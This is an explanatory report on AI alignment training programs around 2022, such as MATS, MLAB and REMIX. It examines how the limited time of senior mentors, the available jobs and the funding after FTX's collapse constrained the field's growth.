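# The mentorship bottleneck and the criticism of rapid growth in AI alignment training around 2022

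## Alignment training programs around 2022 and the complaints about them

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more powerful, whatever the effect on safety. Around 2022, several new programs were training people to do alignment research, and some people in the field objected that the programs were expanding it faster than it could handle. Most of the programs grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and had come to see advanced AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity. Its members use the term "field-building" for this kind of recruiting, training and support.

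*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022), the most detailed count of the time, estimated that this small field had about 300 people working full-time on technical AI safety, with a range of 99 to 558, and about 100 on non-technical work such as governance. It drew on each organization's staff pages, publication lists and LinkedIn, and counted engineers and analysts as researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind had about 20 technical people each, and Anthropic had about 15. The largest entry, with 80 people, was "Other", which included independent researchers, graduate students and participants in the training programs. Some of the 300 were therefore beginners, and considerably fewer than 300 could supervise a beginner.

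Most other estimates from 2022 were lower. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that the technical field had about 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017, compared with more than 100,000 working on capabilities. The person who made the September count thought the capabilities figure was far too high, since most machine-learning researchers do not push the state of the art forward. The field was also young. Of the eighteen entries for which the September count gave a founding year, nine dated from 2021 or 2022.

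Supporters of rapid growth argued partly that because few people worked on the problem, one more should make a larger difference. They also expected field-building to multiply effort. 80,000 Hours argues in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that an hour of it may enable many hours of research by other people, and credits it with much of the field's growth to more than a thousand people by 2025. The case for growth was also stronger if very powerful AI was only years away, because many people would then have to work on different parts of the problem at once and would need training soon. With decades available, a few researchers could work through it slowly, each building on the last.

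### The pipeline and its programs

A newcomer typically started with an introduction to the field, went on to technical training, and then did a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who supervised the work. People in the field called this sequence the pipeline.

The usual introduction to alignment was AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course run by the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Before the course existed, people might spend months or years reading scattered blog posts to find out who was working on what. The AI researcher Richard Ngo put the main readings into a curriculum. In the summer of 2021, 168 participants read for about two hours a week for seven weeks and discussed the readings in groups of about five with a facilitator. An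 optional four-week project followed. For one round in 2022, the organizers received 450 applications and offered 342 places. The format was easy to expand because facilitators had to know the material but did not have to direct research.

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught engineering skills. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, announced it in late 2021 as three weeks of intensive teaching for about 20 people, with an optional fourth week for projects. Twenty-eight people took part, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (May 2022), which offered about 40 places for the next round. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. They rebuilt well-known neural networks from scratch, including the language models BERT and GPT-2, then trained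 and examined them. Some were surprised at how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped design it, thought alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so students might as well learn the systems first. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round.

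The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, to offer mentored research. It ran a trial in late 2021 with Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the only mentor. For the summer of 2022, SERI planned several weeks of part-time reading on one researcher's agenda (a connected program of questions and methods), a two-week "research sprint" to test the fit between mentor and scholar, and eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley. Applicants answered questions written by each mentor. Those who finished received $22,000 in grants, in addition to housing and other expenses. This first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to the *Summer 2022* page on MATS's site. The next cohort, in the winter, had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*.

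Refine, the smallest of the four with five participants, tried to produce new research directions instead of more researchers for existing ones. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI company in London, as a three-month paid fellowship in conceptual alignment research, which involves formulating the problem and possible solutions rather than running experiments. Participants spent the first month studying the assumptions behind existing approaches and the rest developing their own ideas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) ruled out another cohort for the foreseeable future.

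Few people went through these programs strictly in order. SERI MATS wanted applicants who knew as much about alignment as a graduate of the reading course, but MLAB had no such requirement, and about half of its expected participants already had jobs. In 2022 one round of the introductory course had more than 300 places, the two bootcamps together had about 70, and the summer's mentored research program had 31. Many people who took the course didn't plan to become researchers, but those who did found far fewer places at the next stage.

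| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | Ngo and Hubinger lead a first trial of AGI Safety Fundamentals for ten organizers of local groups |
| July–August 2021 | The course runs online for 168 participants |
| Late 2021 | SERI tries out MATS with Hubinger as the only mentor |
| January 2022 | The first MLAB brings 28 people to Berkeley |
| June–September 2022 | SERI MATS runs its first full-scale cohort |
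| August–September 2022 | Redwood schedules the second MLAB |
| Autumn 2022 | Refine's only cohort finishes |
| November 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders funded much work of this kind, collapses |
| Winter 2022–23 | MATS grows to 58 fellows and adds staff to coach them alongside their mentors |
| May 2023 | MATS publishes a reply to critics of rapid growth |

### Opinion just before 2022

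Shortly before most of these programs reached full size, a field-builder interviewed sixteen people about how to improve the pipeline. The sample was not random, because it included some people the interviewer already wanted to talk to, and the interviewer was reluctant to approach very senior researchers for fear of wasting their time. As a result, it leans toward organizers and people trying to enter the field rather than senior researchers.

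Many of the sixteen interviewees wanted the field to grow. The interviewer warned against reading much into this, because so many people were trying to enter the field that a proposal to expand it was almost certain to be popular. One anonymous interviewee argued for growth, saying that $10 billion seemed a reasonable sum to spend on alignment researchers. At $60,000 a year, that would buy more than 166,000 years of work, while the field was getting perhaps 200 years of work annually. The interviewee concluded that anyone with the aptitude and a real will to try deserved funding, and added that too many weak researchers could hardly be the problem, since cutting the weakest 5% would remove only about ten people.

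People agreed much less on how to grow. Hubinger thought that no existing organization could expand rapidly and wanted a new one to house people. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, a group that advised newcomers, proposed asking the major organizations why they were not twice as big, and suspected that money was not the reason. Hepburn thought part of the trouble was that judging a would-be researcher is slow and expensive, and that reviewers would rather turn down a good candidate than have to defend a bad choice. Shimi, who had not yet started Refine, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which money was available but places to work were not, and setting up a new organization required experienced people. Another interviewee said that few people could both do alignment research and manage others doing it, as the head of a university laboratory does, and that those skills take time to develop.

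In these conversations, people who wanted the pipeline to work had already raised the worries that critics later voiced about the programs. An interviewee known as Janus, from the open research group EleutherAI, feared that outreach would attract many capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher it gained, though so many people already worked on capabilities that a few more might matter little. Hepburn thought that if funders lowered the bar, they would need to keep the weaker researchers somewhat separate to avoid pulling the community down. Hubinger said that newcomers need a working picture of AI and its dangers, and that the easiest way to get one is to copy somebody else's. Copying saves years, but it can also turn into deference, where a junior person adopts a senior person's view without checking the reasons for it.

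### The three complaints

Opposition had become more organized by 2022. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from late 2025, Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, recalled that an influential 2022 memo had argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd had answered such critics in a May 2023 post for MATS, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, which begins by listing three complaints. Kidd called the concerns real and important, but the list is a defender's summary in Kidd's own words. The post doesn't name the critics (later sections of this report do), and one reader asked for links.

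The first complaint was that the programs produced more aspiring alignment researchers than there were jobs or training places. An organizer can set up a reading group for hundreds of people in a few months, but a research team that could employ even ten of them takes much longer to build. One shortage is in absorption capacity, the number of newcomers that organizations and funders can pay and supervise. An earlier shortage, the mentorship bottleneck, arises because senior researchers have time to mentor only a limited number of newcomers. The programs' organizers did not dispute this bottleneck, and in the spring of 2022 SERI described mentor time as its limiting constraint. Competition for places has since increased sharply. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*.

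The second complaint was that the programs contributed to AI progress and the excitement around it by encouraging talented people who would end up doing capabilities research. Someone who learns to build and train language models for alignment work can use the same skill at a company that wants more powerful models. When efforts meant to improve safety contribute to capabilities in this way, it is called capabilities spillover. A program's share of the blame depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. A doctoral student in machine learning was probably headed for the AI industry anyway, but a web developer may not have been. The complaint applies most strongly to engineering courses such as MLAB. MATS made this distinction itself, pointing out that it required prior knowledge of AI safety for admission and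 that MLAB had not.

The third complaint was about the quality of thinking in the field, which Kidd's critics expected to suffer from "too many naive or overly deferent viewpoints". A commenter on the post noted that this phrase combines two problems whose solutions conflict. Newcomers hold naive views partly because they learn from other newcomers, but sending them to experienced people encourages deference. Kidd's reply was almost entirely about deference to mentors, with little about dilution. By late 2025 Kidd claimed not to understand the worry about dilution at all, arguing that funders and the more advanced programs could maintain their standards however many people joined at entry level.

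## How senior researchers' time limited training

Unlike reading groups and bootcamps, mentored research could not expand without more established researchers. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo from the same month as the reply to critics, argued that the field's growth depended on research leads, who could set a research direction and supervise others in it. More engineers can speed up an existing project, but a new project needs a new lead. Kidd thought the best way to produce one was to put a newcomer under a good mentor, among peers doing the same. The field therefore had to use senior researchers' time to produce more senior researchers, which made the bottleneck hard to remove.

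### What a mentor adds to a course

A reading course can teach newcomers what researchers have found and which problems they consider open, but nobody on the course looks at a half-finished experiment and explains why it won't answer the question. Around the start of 2023, an independent researcher in London who had come close to getting jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture said that without such feedback, ideas developed slowly and it was hard to know whether to stick with one or try something else. Kidd's memo gives a reason why the lack of feedback might be worse in alignment than in other sciences. The field has little "ground truth", meaning results that plainly show whether an idea was right, so newcomers depend more on an experienced person's judgment.

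Mentors also help choose the research problem. At AI Safety Camp, an older program in which teams of newcomers work on a project, participants often picked poor projects that the mentors they approached were not very interested in. The organizers then had mentors propose the projects instead. MATS mentors varied in how much they steered. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), about a quarter of participants reported total control over their research direction, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere in between. One participant believed they would have spent the summer on much less promising work without their mentor's sense of what was worth doing.

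Some of what mentors know is not written down. Hubinger thought newcomers could not get a working picture of AI risk from reading alone, because they needed to question someone who had one. SERI (2022) also said that a reading list was worse than one-to-one work for many participants, and that the fastest way to learn alignment theory was from a mentor.

Finally, a mentor who has watched someone work for two months can vouch for them. Hepburn had met capable people who couldn't show their ability on an application, and Shimi thought it was hard to get funding without a personal recommendation. MATS relied heavily on mentors' endorsements when it chose scholars for its four-month extension, and mentors' opinions could also reach outside funders.

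Scholars credited mentors with only part of the value of MATS. In the summer of 2023, 61% said that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. The following winter, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others named their peers. Scholars who already had some connection to the field, such as an internship, tended to give mentors more of the credit, while newcomers got more from meeting other researchers in Berkeley.

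### The arithmetic of a mentor's week

Hubinger's trial for SERI in late 2021 shows how little time a single mentor could spread over a group. Hubinger met each of 14 participants for half an hour a week while they worked through shared readings and then summarized and extended an existing piece of research. Hubinger then cut the group in half and met each of the remaining seven for an hour a week while they tried to solve an open problem. Both stages took the same amount of time:

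14 people × ½ hour = 7 hours a week

7 people × 1 hour = 7 hours a week

According to SERI, the first stage lasted six weeks and participants were expected to work ten hours a week, so each half-hour meeting supported ten hours of study and writing. The research stage was to last two months. Together the two stages come to about 100 hours of meetings, or roughly 14 hours for each of the seven people who finished. Hubinger also had to read and judge the 10 to 15 posts from the first stage.

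The same calculation works for a whole field. If there are *M* mentors, each mentor gives *H* hours a week, and each newcomer needs *h* hours a week, the field can train *M* × *H* ÷ *h* newcomers at once. To train more newcomers without finding more mentors, an organizer has to get more hours from each mentor or spend fewer hours on each newcomer.

Mentoring left senior researchers less time for their own research. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) asked mentors what they would give up to take on one more scholar, and 95% said time on their own projects. Scholars that winter reported a median of two hours a week communicating with a mentor, and an average of three. With 63 scholars and about 20 mentors, the average works out to eight or nine hours a week for each mentor, somewhat more than Hubinger's seven. The true figure was probably lower because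 one meeting could serve several scholars.

### An illustrative growth model

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the bottleneck could tighten even as the field trained new mentors. Suppose the field starts with 10 mentors, each of whom trains five people a year. A tenth of those people become mentors three years later, and nobody leaves. The field starts with 50 applicants, exactly enough to fill the places, and the number doubles every year.

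| Year | Mentors | Training places | Applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 400 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 800 |

The first group of 50 produces five mentors, who start in year three, and the next group produces five more in year four. By then, the number of mentors has doubled but applicants have increased sixteenfold, so the field can take only one applicant in eight, where it once had room for all of them. If a tenth of the mentors also stopped mentoring each year, only about 16 would be left in year four.

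The shortage in this model comes mostly from the doubling of applicants. In the long run, the number of mentors grows by about 30% a year. If applicants grew at the same rate, about 143 people would compete for the 100 places in year four, instead of 800. Organizers had some control over applicant numbers because they decided how widely to advertise, but public interest in AI was growing regardless.

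On the supply side, several changes would help:

| Change to the model | Mentors in year 4 | Places in year 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 20 | 100 |
| A fifth of trainees become mentors | 30 | 150 |
| Each mentor trains ten people | 30 | 300 |
| Trainees become mentors after one year | 51 | 253 |
| A fifth become mentors, after one year | 160 | 800 |

The three-year wait affects the number of mentors most. With that wait, 80% of trainees would have to become mentors to keep up with applicants who double every year. With a one-year wait, 20% would be enough. Doubling the number of people each mentor trains produces even more places by year four, but this assumes that people learn as much from half the attention. If the share who go on to mentor falls by half as a result, the field is back to 20 mentors.

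### Redwood and REMIX

In March 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood Research wrote that it had taken on more junior people than it could supervise. The critics included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They objected that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers. Its most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate, the usual minimum for a research scientist at a major AI lab. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had much more experience but only advised part-time. The critics partly blamed the lack of senior staff for two disruptive changes of research direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs.

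Redwood had also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations a neural network performs internally. The critics concluded from conversations that many REMIX projects had inadequate research mentorship and failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also questioned whether the program had been justified at all, because Redwood did not intend to pursue this research for more than another six months.

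This is second-hand testimony from people who withheld their names, and it includes no count of failed projects or supervision hours. But the ratio of participants to staff makes it plausible. Redwood's research team had 15 people at its peak and 10 by the time of the critique, so REMIX had between two and five participants for each researcher, counting junior ones.

Redwood read a draft before publication and sent corrections. The critics included two of its objections in their text, neither of them about supervision in REMIX. Redwood considered its work on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network's behavior, more significant than the critics did. It also disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not see work culture and diversity as pressing.

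Two supporters of growth commented on Redwood's troubles later that year. In May, Kidd agreed with part of the diagnosis, writing that Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2023) called Redwood a mostly successful experiment. Hobbhahn argued that even on the worst interpretation, it had produced many talented researchers, and that MLAB and REMIX were worth trying for what they taught and for what the field learned from them. Hobbhahn's argument could be true even if the critics were right about supervision.

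### How programs stretched mentors' time

Programs could not easily create mentors, so they tried to free the ones they had from everything except mentoring. SERI interviewed the candidates for Hubinger's trial and handled the logistics. The program also gave later cohorts housing, offices and money, so a researcher could take on several people without employing them. SERI called the program "mentor-centered" and let mentors leave whenever they wanted.

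Choosing scholars was harder to delegate, because mentors wanted people suited to their own research. SERI would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one who would use up a mentor's time. Having each mentor write the application questions shifted much of the work onto applicants. By the summer of 2023, one mentor was asking them to spend about ten hours, and no more than 20, working on a small open problem. Rocket and colleagues reported that 461 people applied that summer and 69 got in. One mentor found nobody good enough. Even so, MATS decided afterward that some of the scholars had not been worth their mentors' time, and that a better application form could have identified them.

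For the next cohort, MATS hired a company to test applicants' programming, but it could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors therefore had to review every application by hand to decide who should take the test, which partly defeated the purpose of testing. For years, each group of mentors reviewed its own applications. MATS first reviewed them centrally in the summer of 2026, when about 2,200 people entered the selection process.

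Another method was to start with a large group and cut it partway through, as Hubinger had done. Neel Nanda, who mentors research in mechanistic interpretability, took this furthest, accepting 30 people for a five-week training phase in the winter of 2023–24 and keeping ten. For the first three weeks participants attended lectures and reading groups, watched Nanda do research live, and practiced in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose mainly on the results. An hour-long lecture takes the same amount of a mentor's time whether ten people attend or 30, while half-hour individual meetings with 30 people take 15 hours. Nanda was still using this method in 2026, with a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, according to DMANET's mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

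Much of the burden of this method falls on the people who are cut. In Nanda's group that winter, 20 of the 30 gave up five weeks and did not get a place in the main program. MATS thought the training was probably worthwhile for them anyway. It pointed out that many people chose to sit in with no chance of going further, and quoted a former trainee who was not selected but found out whether the field was a good fit. That testimonial may not be representative, because people who regretted the training had less reason to write one.

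Scholars also gave one another feedback. MATS told its critics in 2023 that scholars had far more contact with their peers than with their mentors. One scholar from that summer, who spent all day discussing research with the others, guessed that getting quick reactions to ideas had improved the process of refining them by a factor of three. Seven former scholars also helped a MATS staff member grade the plans in which that summer's scholars described the danger they wanted to address and how their project would help. But a fellow scholar has no more experience of research failing than the person asking for advice, and a reference from one doesn't carry much weight with an employer.

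### Scholar support and evaluation

In the winter of 2022–23, MATS added a staff of coaches, which it called Scholar Support. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each scholar, and they spent it on the technical side of the research. The coaches helped scholars plan projects, manage their time, think about careers and get more out of their meetings with mentors.

MATS kept these coaches out of evaluation, a separation it called "air-gapping", after the practice of keeping a secure computer off any network. Mentors had a say in who continued in the program and might advise outside funders, so scholars who were stuck or falling behind had a reason to hide it from them. They could tell a coach instead without their evaluators finding out. A Community Manager, who dealt with personal conflicts and mental health, worked under the same rule. One reader of the summer 2023 retrospective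 thought that evaluators would ideally be trustworthy enough to hear about such problems themselves, but didn't know how to achieve that.

That summer there were five coaches for 60 scholars. Forty-nine scholars met a coach at least once, and ten accounted for half of the coaching hours. Scholars who used the service rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10. They thought it had given them an average of 22 extra productive hours over eight weeks, but the median was eight. The size of the grant they would have wanted in place of the coaching varied even more, with an average of $3,705, a median of $750 and one answer of $40,000. A minority evidently got a great deal out of the coaching, but these estimates are scholars' own guesses about what would have happened without it, and MATS had no comparison group.

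Rocket and colleagues also tested whether coaches did something mentors would not. They asked scholars how much of the value of coaching their mentor could have provided with enough time, and 35% answered little or none, half answered some, and 15% answered nearly all. More than half thought their mentor probably or definitely would not have given them extra time if asked.

MATS soon had second thoughts about strict confidentiality, because coaches didn't know what mentors wanted from a project and mentors didn't hear about difficulties they could have solved. In the autumn of 2023, MATS tried out a new role, the research manager, with the mentor Ethan Perez. The research manager held a compulsory weekly research meeting with each of Perez's scholars and sent him a weekly report on their progress and problems. MATS liked the result so much that research management mostly replaced Scholar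 Support that winter. MATS had planned for managers to pass on information only with the scholar's consent, but the person helping a scholar now reported to the person judging them. Scholars could still go to the Community Manager for more confidential help.

Scholars rated research management at 7.9 out of 10, the same as the earlier coaching, and mentors gave it 7.7. The median scholar reported ten extra productive hours over ten weeks. Among the fifteen or so mentors who answered, the median gain was only four hours, or 24 minutes a week, which is not enough to take on another scholar at two hours a week. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have provided the same help themselves, and 57% said probably not. Research managers therefore mainly gave scholars help they would otherwise have gone without. The managers' lack of seniority was also a limit, since 40%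 of the mentors who worked with one thought the manager could use more research experience.

In 2024, according to MATS, it had two full-time research managers for scholars in London who were continuing their projects after the main program. MATS still offered research management for the winter of 2027.

### Mentor numbers since 2022

MATS has published the sizes of several cohorts. They show the number of mentors growing much faster than the number of people they mentored:

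| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The retrospective for winter 2023–24 gives the number of mentors as both 20 and 23. The latest figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. In four years the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold and the number of fellows about fourfold.

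If a hundred mentors had each taken as many people as the seven mentors did in 2022, MATS would have had room for about 440 fellows in the summer of 2026, or one in five of the people who entered the selection process, but it took 120. The comparison is rough, because some mentors in 2026 belonged to groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team and may have shared fellows. Each mentor may also have given fewer hours than mentors did in 2022. But a simple lack of willing mentors cannot explain why MATS stayed so small.

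Willing mentors had also become easier to find. In the summer of 2023, MATS turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor. For the summer of 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS ended up with 57 mentors. It may have judged, however, that many of the applicants had too little experience or the wrong research interests.

As early as 2023, MATS lacked the money to admit as many scholars as its mentors were prepared to take in either the summer or the winter program, so it rationed places among the mentors. For the winter, MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30, which made room for about 18 more scholars. MATS continued to describe mentor time as a bottleneck in both retrospectives, adding funding in the second. The two could both limit the program because mentors capped how many scholars they would take, and the budget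 kept MATS below that cap.

Places have also become expensive. For the winter of 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. At those rates, funding the 320 additional fellows that a hundred mentors could have taken at the 2022 ratio would cost almost $14 million, before housing and staff.

The shortage of mentors was also much worse in some subjects than in others. MATS approached seven researchers in AI governance and strategy for the summer of 2023, and only one was interested in mentoring. Before the two cohorts that followed the winter of 2023–24, it approached another 25, and seven were interested. MATS suggested that other fellowships already employed most of the available governance mentors. Programs competed for technical mentors too. Some who mentored for MATS in the winter of 2023–24 said they would otherwise have mentored in another program, so MATS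 may have reduced the number of mentors available elsewhere.

### Whether junior researchers could mentor

Hobbhahn accepted that mentorship was a huge bottleneck but thought the field was wrong to treat the supply of mentors as fixed. Every senior researcher was once junior, and Hobbhahn thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, either because they had managed people in another field or because they had good research instincts from the start. Hobbhahn also thought many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues, high salaries and little reason to take on newcomers. New organizations would give more people a place to learn to mentor. Hobbhahn expected these organizations to make mistakes but thought that was better than leaving newcomers to work alone or not at all. Hobbhahn had just founded one, Apollo Research, and acknowledged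 the bias.

In the growth model, this means shortening the three-year wait, which is the most effective way to get more mentors. If it could be done without lowering standards, the bottleneck would be much less serious than critics feared.

Some former MATS participants did become mentors. Vivek Hebbar was already on SERI's list of 17 mentors for the winter of 2022–23, when the program was about a year old. He then joined MIRI, which, according to Kidd, hired five people immediately after a long hiring freeze. Hobbhahn also became a mentor. But these are two of the program's best-known successes, so they are weak evidence of how a typical participant would do.

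In the summer of 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate how well each scholar could steer a research project independently. A score of 7 meant that the scholar could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and a 10 meant that they could lead a research team. The average was 7.1, which suggests that mentors thought the typical scholar could work independently after two months in Berkeley but was not ready to lead others. Not every mentor answered, and their standards differed. One commented that 9s and 10s felt wrong unless a scholar obviously deserved them, so some of the 7s and 8s may have gone to very promising people.

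If its critics described it accurately, REMIX showed what happened when an organization with few senior researchers took on dozens of juniors at once. MATS tried out new mentors more cautiously. When it allocated limited places in 2023, it reasoned that giving a new mentor one scholar could be worth more than giving an experienced mentor an eighth scholar. A poor mentor could then set back only one scholar, and a good one could take more next time. Scholars in both 2023 cohorts rated their mentors at about 8 out of 10 on average, but MATS did not publish separate ratings for new and experienced mentors. Those ratings would be the most direct test of Hobbhahn's claim.

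### Whether the shortage would last

Another reply to the critics is that people who enter the field today will not be ready to mentor for years, so their career choice should depend on how scarce mentors will be then. A participant in one online discussion argued that, with so many junior people now, there should be more senior people in about ten years and the shortage should be smaller. Another participant answered that, without other evidence, it was safer to assume that today's bottlenecks would continue.

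The same participant raised a difficulty with the argument. If people need a mentor's time to become senior, more applicants do not produce more senior people, because the mentors cannot take on more people. In the growth model, the number of mentors in year four is 20 whether 100 people apply or 800. A larger pool helps only indirectly, by letting mentors select people who need less help or are more likely to stay, and by including some who can learn without the field's mentors, for example in a good doctoral program.

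MATS's numbers since 2022 support the optimistic view more than the model does. Its number of mentors grew fourteenfold in four years, while the number in the model only doubled. The model assumes that all new mentors come from the field's own trainees, but MATS had other sources. Sixteen of its 23 mentors in the winter of 2023–24 had not mentored for it before, and some of them were already established researchers. MATS has not published how many of its hundred mentors in 2026 entered the field as beginners around 2022, so the growth could be due as much to better recruitment as to earlier trainees becoming experienced enough to mentor.

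The wait also matters more to people who expect very powerful AI soon. One such person, among the sixteen interviewed before the programs expanded, thought that building up a movement made sense over 15 to 20 years. For someone who expected such AI within five years, a shortage that took ten to resolve itself would end too late.

MATS has begun to spend more on people who have been through the first stage of training. Its Autumn 2026 cohort could apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding after the ten-week program, up from a four-month extension in 2023. According to MATS, its new Residency supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious agenda of their own. In the 2023 extension, mentors met with most scholars less often as the scholars became more independent. If the longer programs work the same way, they could turn more trainees into research leads while using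 relatively little of a mentor's time.

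## Whether organizations could hire the people trained

Longer programs only postpone the question of who will pay for a trainee's research afterward. The field's capacity to absorb trainees is a separate limit from the supply of mentors in training programs, and depends on money, managers and the number of organizations that can hire.

### Why jobs can run out when training goes well

Training programs produce new graduates every year, and a mentor who finishes with one group can take another. Employers still have last year's recruits on the payroll, so they can hire new graduates only when they expand or when somebody leaves.

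Suppose a hypothetical field employs 300 people, a tenth of them leave each year, and its programs train 200 good researchers a year. Departures would open 30 jobs, so employers would have to create another 170 in the first year to hire everyone, which means growing by 57%. If they kept hiring all 200 graduates each year, the field would grow toward 2,000 people, the size at which about 200 would leave each year. If employers grew by 20% instead, they would have 90 openings in the first year, and 110 graduates would go without a job even if they were well trained.

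In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn estimated that a researcher in a new group would cost $100,000 to $300,000 a year, including computing and office space. At that rate, 2,000 people would cost $200 million to $600 million a year. Hobbhahn thought philanthropists were spending tens of millions a year on AI safety. AI companies pay their own safety staff, so philanthropists would not have had to cover the whole sum, but they still could not have funded growth on that scale in 2023.

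The number of managers also limits hiring. An organization that can afford ten recruits but has two managers, each with time for three, can hire only six. After talking to people at a few existing organizations, one of Hobbhahn's readers concluded that expanding them was much harder than it looked. The reader had previously thought expansion was the simplest option. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of all the others.

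### The funding shock of November 2022

FTX's charitable foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future Fund*, it had granted about $100 million before it shut down in November. The foundation had quickly become a major funder of "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes AI safety.

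That month Open Philanthropy, the main remaining funder, paused most of its new longtermist commitments. It expected many of FTX's grantees to turn to it for money. Its capital had also shrunk as the stock market fell, particularly the shares of Meta, which its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had co-founded as Facebook. The longtermist community was also growing, partly because of the training programs, so more projects would have needed money even without FTX's collapse.

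Kidd estimated that about 30% of longtermist funding was gone and concluded that programs should be more selective, admitting people who were very likely to go into safety research. Kidd also wanted programs to encourage participants to seek money and supervision elsewhere, for example from academics in machine learning.

The pause lasted until around the end of December. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months and worked out how far down the list it could afford to fund. About 40% of the money in those grants would have met the new standard, according to Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023). Another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, such as the grant being quick to evaluate. Open Philanthropy's best single estimate of the share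 that would have qualified was 55%.

Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects were now looking for money, so the 45% was not a cut in spending. It was an estimate of how much of Open Philanthropy's past giving would fail a stricter test, while Kidd's 30% was an estimate of how much money had disappeared. Someone applying for a first grant in 2023 faced the stricter test even if total spending went up.

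Part of the scarcity was deliberate, because Open Philanthropy wanted its capital to last for decades. If it had roughly doubled its spending, the money would have run out in about 20 years. People who expected very powerful AI within ten years had reason to want it to spend faster. One reader of the November announcement urged Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending significantly over the next year or so. Another argued that the people and ideas were all still there, so each remaining dollar should do more good than before. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove that a project was worth rescuing.

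Funders were also short of people to evaluate proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who handled Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, explained in a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that nobody else there worked mainly on such grants, and that Cotra had no staff. Cotra started in November 2022 and spent the first few months dealing full-time with applicants affected by FTX's collapse. Cotra chose not to invite open applications because one person could not have kept up with them. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but a newcomer with a good plan for a research group could still struggle to get it considered.

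### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Hobbhahn thought the field needed many more employers, and judged from the applications to Apollo Research's current hiring round that one could probably staff a handful of new organizations. Many of the applicants worked at leading software companies or could have. Hobbhahn also pointed out that most industries expect a recruit to contribute little for the first couple of months and treat that time as an investment. AI safety organizations, by contrast, could insist on people who were useful from the first day, which suited the employers but shut out people who needed only a little training.

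Hobbhahn's best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many people able to contribute as there were places available. The low figure counts people who could do meaningful work within a month of being hired, and the high figure counts those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. Hobbhahn had no solid method and hoped someone else would do the estimate properly. The guess rested on impressions from Apollo's applications, from people rejected by MATS, MLAB, REMIX and the big AI companies, from MATS graduates struggling to find full-time work, and from conversations with other employers. Hobbhahn kept the underlying numbers private to protect confidential information.

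People who could contribute within a month mainly lacked a job. People at the other end of the range also needed several months of a good mentor's time, which was scarce too. New organizations with enough money could have hired the first group fairly quickly, but hiring the second would have required many more supervisors.

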